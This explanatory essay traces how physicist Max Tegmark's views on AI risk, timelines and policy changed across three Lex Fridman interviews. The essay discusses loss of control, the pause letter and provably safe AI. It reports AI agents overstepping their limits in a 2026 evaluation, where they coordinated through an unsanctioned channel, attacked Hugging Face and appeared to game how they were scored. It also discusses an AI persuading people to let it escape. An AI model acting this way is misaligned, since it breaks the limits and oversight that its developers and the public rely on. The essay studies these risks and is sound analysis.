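# How Max Tegmark's position on AI risk changed across three Lex Fridman interviews (2018, 2021, 2023)

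## Tegmark's work on AI risk before the first interview

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the author of *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book about artificial intelligence. He is president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that he and four others founded in 2014 to reduce the risks of powerful technologies. Lex Fridman, an MIT researcher and podcast host, has interviewed him three times, in 2018 (episode 1), 2021 (episode 155) and 2023 (episode 371). In the first interview, Tegmark urged people to think about what kind of future they wanted from AI. By the third, he was leading a campaign to pause the training of the largest models for six months.

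About four years before his first interview with Fridman, Tegmark put his name to the claim that AI might be the last big event in human history. He therefore recognized that AI could be dangerous well before the interviews began and GPT-4 appeared.

### From cosmology to machine learning

Tegmark spent about a quarter of a century on cosmology before he turned to AI. Danaylov (2018), in *Physicist Max Tegmark on Life 3.0*, credited him with more than 200 technical papers and two popular books. In the earlier book, *Our Mathematical Universe*, he argued that physical reality is a mathematical structure. In the January 2021 *Max Tegmark* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said he had moved his MIT research from physics to machine learning almost five years earlier, which puts the move in about 2016. He recalled that some colleagues were polite about it but seemed to think he had lost his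 mind.

Tegmark approached AI as a physicist. In the 2018 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Max Tegmark*, he said that he and a nearby water bottle are made of the same quarks and electrons, and that only the pattern of information processing makes him more intelligent than the bottle. If that is right, no law of physics prevents a machine from being more intelligent than any person. He calls the opposite view carbon chauvinism.

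In his early research on neural networks, Tegmark wrote a paper with Henry Lin and David Rolnick on why such networks work at all. He explained the puzzle to Fridman using images of a million pixels, each black or white. There are 2 to the power of a million such images. A table listing the probability that each one shows a dog would need more entries than the universe has atoms, yet a network of modest size can estimate that probability. The three concluded that only a tiny fraction of all conceivable problems arise from the laws of physics, and that neural networks happen to be good at nearly the same fraction. They also found that depth matters. To multiply a thousand numbers, a network with a single hidden layer needs about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ neurons, while one with many layers needs about 4,000. Tegmark concluded from this work, and from the success of programs built from one very simple kind of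 artificial neuron, that people would probably build human-level AI before they understood the brain, much as they built aeroplanes before mechanical birds.

### The Future of Life Institute

Tegmark worried about AI risk before he changed research fields. In April 2014, prompted by a Hollywood film about a superintelligent machine, he published an article with the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. They complained that hardly anyone was doing serious research on the problem.

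Tegmark co-founded FLI that spring with Jaan Tallinn, who had helped create Skype; the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre; the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, who is Tegmark's wife; and Viktoriya Krakovna, then a doctoral student and later a safety researcher at DeepMind. In January 2015 they brought AI researchers to Puerto Rico with economists, lawyers and people who had been warning about the technology, groups that had mostly failed to engage with one another's arguments. The meeting led to an open letter, signed by thousands of people, with a list of research priorities. Elon Musk then gave FLI $10 million, and that summer it awarded about $7 million, part of it from the Open Philanthropy Project, to 37 teams working on AI safety.

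A second conference followed in January 2017 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on limits to genetic engineering in 1975. The participants produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. One is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another is that advanced AI could be a profound change in the history of life and should be planned for accordingly. FLI quoted this second principle in its pause letter six years later.

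Tegmark recalled in the 2023 interview that many people used to find talk of AI safety kooky and that FLI helped make it mainstream, according to an automated summary, Video Highlight's *Max Tegmark*. He is assessing his own organisation, but the sequence of conference, letter and grants makes the claim believable.

Almost everything FLI asked for in those years was research or voluntary norms, except on weapons. In August 2017 Musk and 116 founders of robotics and AI companies asked the United Nations to act on autonomous weapons. Tegmark, who had worked on the letter, defended it in Science Friday's *What Would An A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like In 10,000 Years?*. He argued that killer robots need no rare materials, so once the great powers mass-produced them, anyone would be able to buy one anonymously for a few hundred dollars. He wanted an international convention like those on biological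 and chemical weapons. In the same interview he said that he didn't think people should try to stop technology, and that stopping it was impossible anyway. So in 2017 he supported banning a particular use of AI, but not holding back the field.

### The argument of *Life 3.0*

Tegmark published *Life 3.0* that same month. The title comes from his classification of living things by how much of themselves they can redesign. He defines life as an information-processing entity that can replicate and retain its complexity, and he divides it into hardware (the body) and software (skills and knowledge). Bacteria are Life 1.0 because evolution fixes both their hardware and their software, and they learn nothing during their lifetimes. Humans are Life 2.0 because they can learn new skills, such as law or Spanish, but can't redesign their bodies. Tegmark allows that minor changes such as pacemakers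 and artificial knees make them Life 2.1. Life 3.0 could redesign its hardware as well. It doesn't exist yet and would most likely be artificial.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as a human, and superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than humans at all of them. Tegmark thought superintelligence might follow soon after AGI. AI research moves at the speed of human engineers, who take years between releases. He told Fridman that if a company could replace 40,000 engineers with equivalent software, research might no longer be limited to that pace, and each generation of machines could design a better one. He therefore considered the point when machines surpass people at AI research more important than the point when they surpass people at everything.

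The book opens with a story about a secret team whose AI makes a fortune and ends up running the world. Tegmark said in Ask Biologist's *Life 3.0* that he wrote the story for the fourth chapter and his editor moved it to the front. He wanted readers to stop thinking about robots, which are old technology, and see how much power intelligence has by itself. A later chapter describes twelve possible outcomes. In some, people live comfortably alongside machines or under the care of a benevolent one. In others, the AI keeps a few humans as a zookeeper keeps animals, or humanity dies out, content to leave the world to its artificial descendants. In the outcome Tegmark named "1984", people use a surveillance state to permanently end research towards superintelligence.

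Tegmark deliberately left the choice among these futures to the reader. He told Science Friday that when students asked him for career advice, he asked where they wanted to be in ten years, and that a student who could name only cancer or a road accident would have a terrible plan. He thought society was planning the same way by imagining AI only through dystopian films.

Tegmark thinks nearly everything is at stake in the choice, because he suspects that humans are the only beings in the observable universe who have advanced far enough to build telescopes. Nobody knows the probability that a given planet produces such beings, so he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. The nearest civilisation is then as likely to be 10¹⁷ metres away as 10¹⁸, or any higher power. If it were much closer than 10¹⁶ metres, people would have noticed it by now. If it is more than 10²⁶ metres away,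 it lies outside the part of space from which light has had time to arrive. Only about ten powers of ten fall between those limits, and there may be many more beyond them, so he thinks the nearest civilisation is probably out of view. The argument depends heavily on the claim that nobody knows the probability, and a biologist with grounds for thinking that life starts easily would put more weight on the nearer distances. But if Tegmark is right, nobody will come to the rescue if humans fail, and billions of years of possible life depend on them. In 2018 he added that if the machines that inherit the cosmos have no conscious experience, the whole thing becomes "a play for empty benches". Fridman asked him about alien life again at the start of the 2023 interview, and he gave much the same estimate.

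Tegmark argues that a machine could be dangerous without malice. He defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, and any machine that people build for a purpose has a goal in this sense, just as a heat-seeking missile does. A clever machine breaks its goal down into smaller ones. A robot told to buy food and cook an Italian dinner has a reason to resist a mugger who tries to smash it, because it couldn't cook if it were broken. A machine with a more ambitious goal has a reason to acquire resources. Tegmark credits this point to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, among others. It allows him to accept the common objection that machines have no evolved fear of death or urge to dominate, and still conclude that they could be dangerous. The last step in his argument is that when two parties want different things, the more intelligent one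 tends to get its way. Humans drove a species of rhinoceros to extinction because they had other goals and were smarter, not because they hated rhinoceroses.

This argument works best for a very capable machine with an open-ended goal. It applies much less to a system that does one limited job and then stops, as Tegmark indicated in 2018 when he singled out open-ended goals. The argument is also conditional. It describes what happens if people build something smarter than themselves with different goals, and it includes neither a date nor a probability. Someone could accept every step and put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or at 90%. Tegmark could therefore repeat the argument unchanged for years while becoming far more frightened.

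The remedy he proposed was alignment, which means getting an AI to understand, adopt and retain the goals people want it to have. Each part is hard. A self-driving car told to reach the airport as fast as possible might follow the instruction literally and deliver its passenger covered in vomit and chased by helicopters. Children who understand their parents' wishes don't always adopt them, and a machine that learns and changes might drop goals it once had. Someone must also decide whose goals to use, and Tegmark didn't want to leave that decision to programmers. He was still fairly hopeful, and compared the situation to that of a two-year-old, who lives safely among far more intelligent people because her parents want what is good for her.

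This work was part of what he called the wisdom race, the contest between the growing power of AI and people's ability to manage it. In the past people won such races by learning from mistakes, inventing the fire extinguisher after fire and the seat belt after the car. With nuclear weapons or superhuman AI, the first mistake could leave no chance to learn from it, so the safety work has to come earlier. Tegmark told Science Friday that the technical problems might take decades to solve, while experts disagreed over whether human-level AI was 30 or 100 years off. His programme of funding safety research while AI development continued made sense on those timelines, but would make much less sense if AGI arrived before the problems were solved.

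### The three interviews

Fridman recorded the first interview for an MIT course on artificial general intelligence that ran in January 2018, and released it as a podcast episode that August. In the interview, Tegmark mentions Switzerland's ban on boiling lobsters alive, announced that January, as recent news, which supports the early recording date. He was therefore speaking before OpenAI released the first of its GPT models, the large language models (neural networks trained to predict text) that would later alarm him.

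The second interview is easier to date. Tegmark talks about the past year's breakthroughs "as we start 2021", and Fridman published the episode that January, about half a year after GPT-3's release.

The third interview came out on 13 April 2023, two weeks after the pause letter. Fridman's introduction gives a count of more than 50,000 signatures, which he must have added later. The Lex Fridman Podcast page for the episode links to the letter but gives no recording date. The conversation touches on an essay about AI that Yuval Noah Harari and others published in the *New York Times* on 24 March. It also seems to draw on a games artist's complaint that the image generator Midjourney had taken the joy out of his job, which the programmer Simon Willison (2023) linked to on 27 March. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems* (2023) dates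 the signature of Bengio, the institute's founder, to 29 March. These dates fit the story that Tegmark and Fridman talked a few hours before the letter came out, but they don't exclude a recording a day or two afterwards. If the story is true, Tegmark was not replying to the letter's critics in the interview.

The three interviews are decent evidence of what Tegmark was willing to say in public at each date, but weaker evidence of what he believed. Fridman chose most of the topics. The first interview was part of a course on AGI, much of the second was about AI and physics, and in the third Tegmark had a campaign to promote. If Tegmark didn't mention a subject, he may just not have been asked about it. He gave probabilities off the cuff. The machine-made transcripts also contain errors (in the first, his colleagues' "Nobel Prize" appears as "an old prize"), so small differences in wording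 are weak evidence of a change. It is safest to compare his answers to the same question, and five questions come up often enough to do this: how long until AGI, how likely a catastrophe is, which danger is most urgent, what people should do about it, and what tone Tegmark takes.

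## What he said in 2018, 2021 and 2023

Tegmark's explanation of how AI could destroy humanity barely changed across the three interviews. By 2021 he already put the chance of extinction at 50% or more if people built AGI without understanding it. His timeline, policy and tone changed much more, mostly after 2021.

Andrej Karpathy transcribed the first two interviews for *Lexicap* using Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition software. Tegmark gave the 50% estimate twice, in different words, so it is unlikely to be a transcription error.

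### How soon AGI might arrive

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2018, Tegmark reported other people's forecasts and gave none of his own. He said that the roboticist Rodney Brooks expected AGI to take at least hundreds of years, while perhaps half of AI researchers expected it "within decades". He thought people shouldn't spend so much time asking what will happen, as if they were bystanders, because they are creating the future. He also said that a machine that could independently produce a proof like Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would probably be quite close to AGI.

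By the second interview, in 2021, GPT-3 could write English that sometimes amazed him. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had made huge progress on predicting the shapes of proteins, and its MuZero had mastered chess, Go and many Atari games without being taught the rules. Even so, he told Fridman that "it might take decades until we have artificial general intelligence". He presented this as good news because he expected alignment to be the hardest problem people had ever tried to solve and thought they would need the time.

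In 2023 he no longer thought they had decades. According to the automated summary of that year's Lex Fridman Podcast episode, he expected a visit from an alien intelligence quite soon, because people were about to build it. A listener who wrote a *Summary* for the Effective Altruism Forum took him to argue that AGI would arrive much faster than most AI safety researchers expected. The main reason was the success of large language models. His forecast clearly moved a lot, but it is hard to say by how many years, because "decades" and "quite soon" aren't dates.

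### Two routes to AGI

In 2018, Tegmark was already worried about machines that nobody understands. His example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which made astonishing chess moves that its creators could explain only with large tables of numbers. He didn't think people could trust such a system with a power grid or a weapon. He wanted to turn it into something equally intelligent that people could understand and perhaps prove theorems about.

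By 2021 this had become the sole focus of his MIT research, under the slogan "intelligible intelligence". He now contrasted it with a strategy he saw in industry, to "make ever bigger systems that we still don't understand" until they were as smart as humans. He called that strategy reckless and said it scared the heebie-jeebies out of him.

He objected to stopping at the neural network. A network multiplies a list of input numbers by other numbers to produce an output. Training adjusts millions of those other numbers, which he calls knobs, until the output is good. This works because a small turn of a knob changes the output only slightly, so the computer can measure whether the turn helped. If the knobs changed random letters in an ordinary computer program, most turns would break it without showing which way to turn next. Some of his colleagues guessed that networks were powerful partly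 because they were inscrutable, which Tegmark called nonsense. He argued that the power comes from the smooth adjustment, so once training has found a good solution, people should be able to translate it into a clearer form without making it worse.

His main example was AI Feynman, a program he and his group had just published. They took 100 equations from the physicist Richard Feynman's textbook lectures. For an equation with six input variables, they filled six columns of a spreadsheet with random numbers and used the equation to calculate the seventh. The program had to recover the equation from the spreadsheet alone, a task called symbolic regression. This is easy if the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, but in general it is very hard because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length.

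AI Feynman first trains a neural network to predict the seventh column. Nobody understands this network, but the program can run it on inputs that weren't in the spreadsheet and check the outputs for simplifying properties. For example, if the output stays the same whenever two inputs rise by equal amounts, only the difference between them matters, so one variable can replace two. The program keeps breaking the problem into smaller pieces in this way until it can solve them. It recovered all 100 equations. Tegmark said it could do in an hour what took Johannes Kepler four years, which was to work out from observations of Mars that its orbit is an ellipse.

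The result is impressive, but the group had generated each spreadsheet from a short formula, so there was always one to find. There may be none for writing an essay or recognising a face. Tegmark's answer was that people already translate what their brains have learned into symbols. Galileo could presumably catch an apple as a boy without knowing any physics, and as an adult he wrote down the parabola it follows. Tegmark saw ordinary language as another example. That is a fair point, but people can explain only some of what they know how to do, and Galileo could not have written down how he recognised his father.

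Tegmark didn't think every part of a system had to be intelligible, though. A car's music player can be a mess if the computer that drives the car is physically separate and has been proven safe. The US military's research agency had already funded an operating system that could be mathematically proven unhackable. He also expected machine learning to help find such proofs, since checking a proof is much easier than discovering one.

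### How likely a catastrophe is

Tegmark made his argument about clashing goals in all three interviews. He used the example of the extinct rhinoceros in 2018 and again in 2021, when he said of AI, "The risk is not malice. It's competence." He also added an example in which humans are the creation that escapes control. Brains evolved because they helped genes get copied, and so did people's appetites for sugar and sex. People then became clever enough to invent diet drinks and birth control, which satisfy those appetites without helping genes get copied.

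In 2023 he told a story about Neanderthals who use advanced biotechnology to create the first *Homo sapiens* (transcript of the clip *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*). An elder worries that the newcomers will outsmart them. The others call him a scaremonger and say that smarter beings will be nicer and will want to keep their creators around, and that the *Homo sapiens* babies are obviously harmless. Tegmark compared the babies to GPT-4. He was afraid of what GPT-4 would grow into, not of GPT-4 itself.

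In 2018 he gave no probability and said only that things could go "horribly wrong". In 2021 he thought that if people built AGI and still had no clue how it worked, there was "at least 50% chance we're going to be extinct before too long". That estimate makes the usual story of a late conversion hard to believe. Later he put the chance at about 50% this century "if we take the dumb route". He went a little further when Fridman asked whether people might stay safe by connecting their brains to AI. Tegmark didn't know which approach to alignment would work, but he was fairly convinced that if none did and people barged ahead anyway, humanity would probably go extinct this century.

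All of these estimates apply only if people build AGI as a black box or without a working method of alignment, and Tegmark didn't say how likely that was. The overall risk depends on that likelihood, so it can change even if nobody changes their mind about how dangerous black boxes are. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if the industry builds black boxes and zero if it doesn't. The overall risk is then 20% if there is a 40% chance that the industry builds them, and 45% if there is a 90% chance.

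In 2021 Tegmark described building black-box systems as one of two strategies in industry, and he was working on the other. By 2023 he thought the industry was racing to build them. He said he was "very confident" that if AGI arrived "very very soon" as a big black box, the heads of companies such as Google and OpenAI would lose control of it. He also guessed that if the race continued, there would be no humans left.

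The 2023 statements sound much worse than the 50% chance he gave in 2021, but the two aren't directly comparable. In 2021 he was estimating the risk from AGI that people don't understand, whenever it arrives, while in 2023 he was talking about AGI that a race produces very soon, leaving less time to fix anything. Losing control is also different from extinction, although Tegmark thinks the first would probably lead to the second. His conditional estimate may have risen somewhat between the two interviews, but it was high in both.

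### Which danger is most urgent

Tegmark called value alignment the "number one key issue" in 2018. In 2021 he still described unaligned AGI as the greatest threat humanity had ever faced, but he didn't think it was the most urgent. He told people obsessed with a *Terminator* scenario to start focusing on "two much more urgent threats", manipulated information and autonomous weapons. The 2021 episode's chapters on these two subjects last about 37 minutes in total, and the one on AI alignment lasts six.

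Tegmark argued that companies such as Facebook and Google had used machine learning to keep people watching advertisements and had underestimated how well it would work. The algorithms learned that anger and resentment hold attention best, whether or not a story is true. He considered these algorithms very simple by AI standards, so he thought it was a mistake to wait until machines could do everything before worrying about loss of control. Near the end of the interview, he joked that the robots were coming to hack people rather than kill them, and that this shouldn't be surprising because puppies hack people too. During the pandemic, he had built a free news site, Improve the News, with sliders that let readers compare coverage from the left and the right, or from establishment and anti-establishment outlets.

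In 2021 Tegmark was worried about autonomous weapons because drones had proved decisive in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh the year before. People still controlled most of them remotely, but an enemy can jam a remote signal, which gives armies a reason to make drones autonomous. Tegmark still wanted the international agreement on such weapons that he had called for in 2017. Sceptics said countries would cheat. He replied with an argument from Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who helped persuade President Nixon to ban biological weapons. Meselson thought even a 1% chance of being caught was usually enough to deter cheating, because a state that already has nuclear weapons gains little from it and could provoke its rival into a full-scale programme. So Tegmark already believed that rival powers could agree to hold back a dangerous technology, but he didn't apply the idea to AGI.

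In 2023 Tegmark treated AGI itself as the urgent danger. The episode's page on the Lex Fridman Podcast site lists long chapters on the pause letter and on maintaining control, and none on autonomous weapons. The chapter lists are only rough evidence of his priorities, but he now treated manipulation as part of the larger problem. He said people were using the algorithms to manipulate other people for profit and power, and that an AI could eventually use the same skill to persuade someone to let it escape.

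### Whether to slow down

In 2018 Tegmark argued against people who thought humanity would be better off without new technology. Without it, he said, an asteroid or a supervolcano would eventually wipe everyone out. He also said that if people want life to spread through the cosmos, "AI is the key to it". He wanted people to agree on a future that excited them, then work out how to get past the obstacles. In the meantime, they could build into machines the values that everyone shares, which he called "kindergarten ethics". His example was the Germanwings pilot who in 2015 instructed his autopilot to descend into the Alps, which it did although it had maps of the mountains. He used this example again in 2021.

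He was already critical of AI companies. He found it funny that their employees on discussion panels kept saying there was nothing to worry about, while academics raised concerns. He quoted the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man believe something when his income depends on not believing it. But he also said that many of these people were privately as worried as anyone else, and that chief executives kept quiet because journalists would illustrate their words with a picture of the Terminator.

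His clearest statement on policy before the pause letter came about two hours into the 2021 interview, when he said "we should not try to slow down the technology". He described this as his general attitude and said people should greatly accelerate investment in safety research. He was annoyed that the US National Science Foundation had just funded six AI institutes, including his own on AI and physics, but none on safety. He said the money for a safety institute had gone to people studying oceans and climate. He wanted to copy the Manhattan Project, whose scientists didn't know which of four methods of enriching uranium would work and so tried them all.

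In the same conversation, Tegmark put the chance of extinction at 50% or more and opposed slowing down. These positions are compatible if, as he thought, the danger came from how people built AGI and they had decades to learn a better way. Money for safety research could then solve the problem without delaying AI. But the research would have to produce results before the companies reached AGI, and he had just said that safety received only a minuscule fraction of the billions going into more powerful AI.

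By 2023 he wanted developers to take a six-month pause from training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He still described the goal as winning the wisdom race. He was also still "quite confident" that people could build powerful AI that they understood and could perhaps prove safe, but he didn't think they could do it before the companies reached AGI. He was more sympathetic to the people running those companies, describing them as idealists caught in a race that none of them could quit on their own, because their shareholders could replace them. He called this kind of trap Moloch, a name the blogger Scott Alexander had used for competition that pushes everyone towards an outcome nobody wants.

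### Tone

In 2018, Fridman said he didn't like people to be terrified, and Tegmark agreed: "I don't think panicking is going to help in any way". Tegmark spent much of the conversation on the benefits of AI, such as curing diseases that doctors now call incurable. He said Elon Musk warned about AI only because Musk appreciated how much there was to lose.

He sounded more divided in 2021. He was excited about AI in physics and optimistic that people could learn to understand neural networks, but he also said extinction would be "an utter epic own goal". When Fridman suggested that brilliant people always seem to find a solution at the last minute, Tegmark said he hoped so but would rather not gamble on it.

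In 2023 he compared AI development to an out-of-control express train and asked why people couldn't have "a little bit of pride in our species". But he also called himself "an optimist fundamentally". Much as in 2021, he thought most people were good and that bad incentives brought out the worst in them. He still believed people could solve the problem if they had more time.

| Question | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 |
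| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How long until AGI? | No forecast of his own; about half of researchers expect it "within decades" | It "might take decades" | Probably very soon |
| How likely is a catastrophe? | No figure; things could go "horribly wrong" | At least a 50% chance of extinction if people build AGI without understanding it | Developers will lose control if AGI comes very soon as a black box; no humans left if the race continues |
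| Which danger is most urgent? | No ranking by urgency; alignment is the key problem | Manipulated information and autonomous weapons | Loss of control over AGI |
| What should people do? | Choose a future they want, then deal with the obstacles | Don't slow the technology down; spend far more on safety and build AI that people understand | Pause training of the largest models for six months |
| What is his tone? | Excited, and opposed to panic | Frightened of black-box AGI, hopeful about intelligible AI | Urgent, but still hopeful |

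## The reasons he gave for the change, and how they have held up

In 2021 Tegmark thought people might have decades to learn how to build AI that they understood. By 2023 he thought they were running out of time. The reason he gave Fridman, in the clip *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, was that AI had become capable faster than many people expected, while policymaking and technical safety research had both gone more slowly.

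### Faster AI, slower safety work

The speed of AI's progress surprised him. Pogue (2015), in *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, quoted him as saying that the things people worried about "might exist in 20 years or 50 years or 100 years". In 2023 he told TIME that AI's power had grown even faster, and regulation had progressed even more slowly, than he would have predicted five years earlier.

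The speed mattered because safety researchers had made plans that depended on having time. Tegmark said many of them had been "banking on" large language models being unable to reach AGI. In that case, companies would eventually have to switch to a kind of AI that people could understand and that might even prove itself safe, and researchers could develop it while the companies' progress stalled. Tegmark's own argument in 2021, that intelligible AI was a better route to AGI than ever bigger black boxes, was also easier to act on if the black boxes were not going to reach AGI.

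GPT-4's design made the assumption much less plausible, although GPT-4 couldn't disprove it because it wasn't AGI. GPT-4 is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. Information passes through its layers in one direction, and each pass produces one word or part of a word. Brains have loops, which let people reconsider a thought before they speak. Without loops, a network can take only a limited number of reasoning steps in each pass. Tegmark said that GPT-4 reasoned remarkably well despite this, and he concluded that human-like intelligence was easier to build than people had thought.

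Researchers who looked inside such networks had also found them wasteful. The networks store a fact such as the Eiffel Tower's location in a huge table of mostly zeros, when an ordinary database could hold it in far less space. According to the listener's *Summary*, Tegmark thought small fixes to problems like this could bring large gains, beyond those from more data and computing power.

That forecast has proved fairly accurate. A language model can partly make up for its lack of loops by writing down intermediate steps, because whatever it writes becomes input for the next pass. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. It did far better at mathematics and programming than its predecessors, but needed much more computation for each answer. Tegmark also hadn't said which fixes would work or how much they would help.

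His prediction to Fridman that the systems he feared would "look nothing like a large language model" has held up less well. He expected people to use language models to invent something better. That may yet happen, but in late 2026 companies were still building their most capable agents around large language models.

His most testable forecast came in 2018, when he said that a machine able to find a proof like Andrew Wiles's would be "probably quite close to AGI". AI has now reached roughly that level. In October 2026 OpenAI published an unreleased model's solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, mostly from a single prompt per problem, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The month before, 25 Fields medalists had accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI can now solve major problems.

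The other half of the forecast is harder to score because "quite close" has no deadline. There is also reason to doubt the inference, because a computer can check proofs automatically, which lets developers train a model on vast numbers of attempts with reliable feedback. They can't do that for most human work, so a machine could match Wiles at proofs while remaining much worse than people at other things. Tegmark's expectation in 2023 that AGI would arrive quite soon is also too vague to score, because he never gave a date. By December 2026, no company had AI that matched people at every cognitive task.

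He was right that safety work and law were behind, and they still are. In June 2025 he told Jan Jekielek of Epoch TV that people were much closer to working out how to build such AI than how to control it. Lawmakers have done more than he might have expected in 2023, when companies were lobbying to keep their models out of the European Union's AI Act. The EU adopted the act in 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. They require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but not to show that they can control an AGI before they build one.

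### The abandoned precautions

Fridman presented Tegmark with the case that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made for releasing models often and openly while they were still weak. Altman had argued that people could learn from these models, and that developers could then stop when they saw signs of human-level intelligence. Tegmark replied that companies had already done the things that safety researchers had spent years warning against.

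One was teaching AI to write code, because a model that programs well can help build its successor. Another was connecting it to the internet. Tegmark enjoyed a joke about this by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky joked that people used to call him stupid for worrying, because developers would obviously keep a powerful AI in a box where they could study it, but developers then built chatbots and put them online.

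The last warning came from Stuart Russell, who argued that nobody should teach AI about human psychology. An AI could learn to cure cancer without reading Daniel Kahneman's book on cognitive biases. Tegmark thought social media companies had already broken this rule with algorithms that learned to hold people's attention. Language models make the rule almost impossible to keep, because a model can't predict what people will write without learning a good deal about people.

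Two weeks after the interview came out, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023) turned these warnings into a "Don't-do-list". Tegmark included manipulation under the rule about the internet and added two rules, against starting an arms race and against giving a powerful AI a public API, an interface that lets other people's programs use the model.

He had explained to Fridman why an API is dangerous. He called GPT-4 an oracle, meaning that it only answers questions. An agent takes in information, decides what to do in pursuit of a goal, and acts. With an API, an outside developer can write a simple loop that prompts the model for the next step, carries it out, feeds back the result and repeats. The oracle then supplies the intelligence for an agent that its maker did not build. People were already doing this in spring 2023 with a program called AutoGPT.

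The warning about code has held up well. In the 2023 interview, Fridman guessed that in about a year AI would let him program five to ten times faster. Tegmark said that if this was typical, a form of self-improvement had already begun, because each generation of software would take a fraction of the time. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. A reader of the AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter quoted the figure there and called it a poor argument for self-improvement because it only counts code.

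The reader has a point, because a programmer can ship more code without making AI any better. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, produced a more useful estimate in November 2026. It found that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This speed-up is much less than eightfold, but it is the effect Tegmark described.

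Tegmark also worried about what this would do to programmers. He said AI was starting to take over work people enjoy, such as art, journalism and coding, rather than only dull or dangerous jobs. He gave no date and no figures for jobs or pay, so his claim is too vague to score. Greater output per engineer doesn't show whether programmers will be worse off either, because a company whose engineers produce eight times as much could employ fewer of them, or it could take on more projects and pay them better.

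His warning about agents came true, though not quite in the way he had described. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. Tegmark told Democracy Now that AI systems now had their own goals, which they could "actively go out and pursue in the world".

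The attack fits his old argument that a machine can do harm without malice while pursuing an ordinary goal. It also bears out a remark from the 2018 Lex Fridman Podcast episode that people could use AI very effectively for hacking. But these were OpenAI's own agents in its own test, so refusing to offer a public API would not have prevented the attack, though keeping the agents off the internet might have. The attack provides little evidence about his other fear, that an AI will persuade someone to let it escape.

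### Moloch and the "suicide race"

Safety researchers had warned against all this, and Tegmark blamed Moloch for companies doing it anyway. He had borrowed the term from Scott Alexander to describe a competitive trap. One of his examples was overfishing. Each crew earns more by catching more fish, whatever the other crews do, so they all keep fishing until there are none left. Similarly, an AI company does better by pressing on whether or not its rivals do, because it can win the market if they hold back and avoid losing it if they don't. Each company therefore presses on, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down.

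He told Fridman that Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had both acknowledged great risks and said they wanted to slow down once things became scary. He said commercial pressure was forcing them to go faster than they were comfortable with. Six months after the pause letter, he told The Guardian that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but that no company could pause alone. His account was weak evidence at the time because he didn't name the leaders, and they had an obvious reason to sound responsible when talking to him.

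Better evidence for Tegmark's argument emerged in 2026. In July more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI companies asked the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman and Hassabis supported him. This is what we would expect if Tegmark is right, since people in a trap need someone outside it to change the rules. A cynic could reply that market leaders also benefit from rules that burden their rivals. When Amodei proposed legislation in November, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused him of seeking that advantage.

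Tegmark used Moloch to explain why companies race, but he also thought they were wrong about what the winner would get. The winner of an ordinary arms race controls its weapon, whereas he argued that whoever builds AGI first will lose control of it and everyone will lose. He therefore called it a suicide race, and wrote in his *TIME* essay that its only winner is "it", meaning the AI. He was still using the phrase in November 2024, when *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race* (Davies, 2024) reported his warning that losing control of AGI would be like walking off a cliff.

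These two arguments don't fit together perfectly. In the fishing example, each crew earns more by fishing harder. If everyone running an AI company were certain that building AGI first meant losing control of it, none of them would gain by being first, and they could all stop without a treaty. The race continues because they think they might keep control, or because they can make a lot of money from weaker systems along the way and nobody knows exactly when control would be lost. Tegmark's case therefore depends on persuading people of a disputed claim, that they can't control AGI built in a hurry.

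He thought people could do it, because they had beaten Moloch before. Evolution gave them compassion, so most people will stop to help a baby lying in the street. They also punish liars and cheats, through gossip in small groups and through laws among strangers. Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* describes a bolder forecast he made in 2024. He predicted that the two governments would intervene, then press other countries to sign a treaty banning AGI until someone had worked out how to control it. The US and China had signed no such treaty by December 2026, and the July letter was still asking Washington to support much less. Since he set no deadline, the forecast has not failed, but little has happened to support it.

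### Proofs from an untrusted AI

Tegmark also proposed a technical solution, which he wanted the extra time to work on. A computer would run a program only if it came with a proof that it would do what people want, whereas antivirus software lets a program run unless it finds something wrong. He had wanted something like this since 2018, when he told Fridman that he would rather have a computer-verified proof that a self-driving car would never swerve into oncoming traffic than hear that the car had trained on lots of data and never crashed.

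He described the procedure in *Provably Safe AI*, a 2025 talk. A person writes a specification, an exact statement of what a program must do. A powerful AI then writes the program, along with a proof that it meets the specification. The program and the proof may be far too long for anyone to follow, but checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof checker can be as short as 350 lines of Python, so people can read it and trust it without having to trust the AI.

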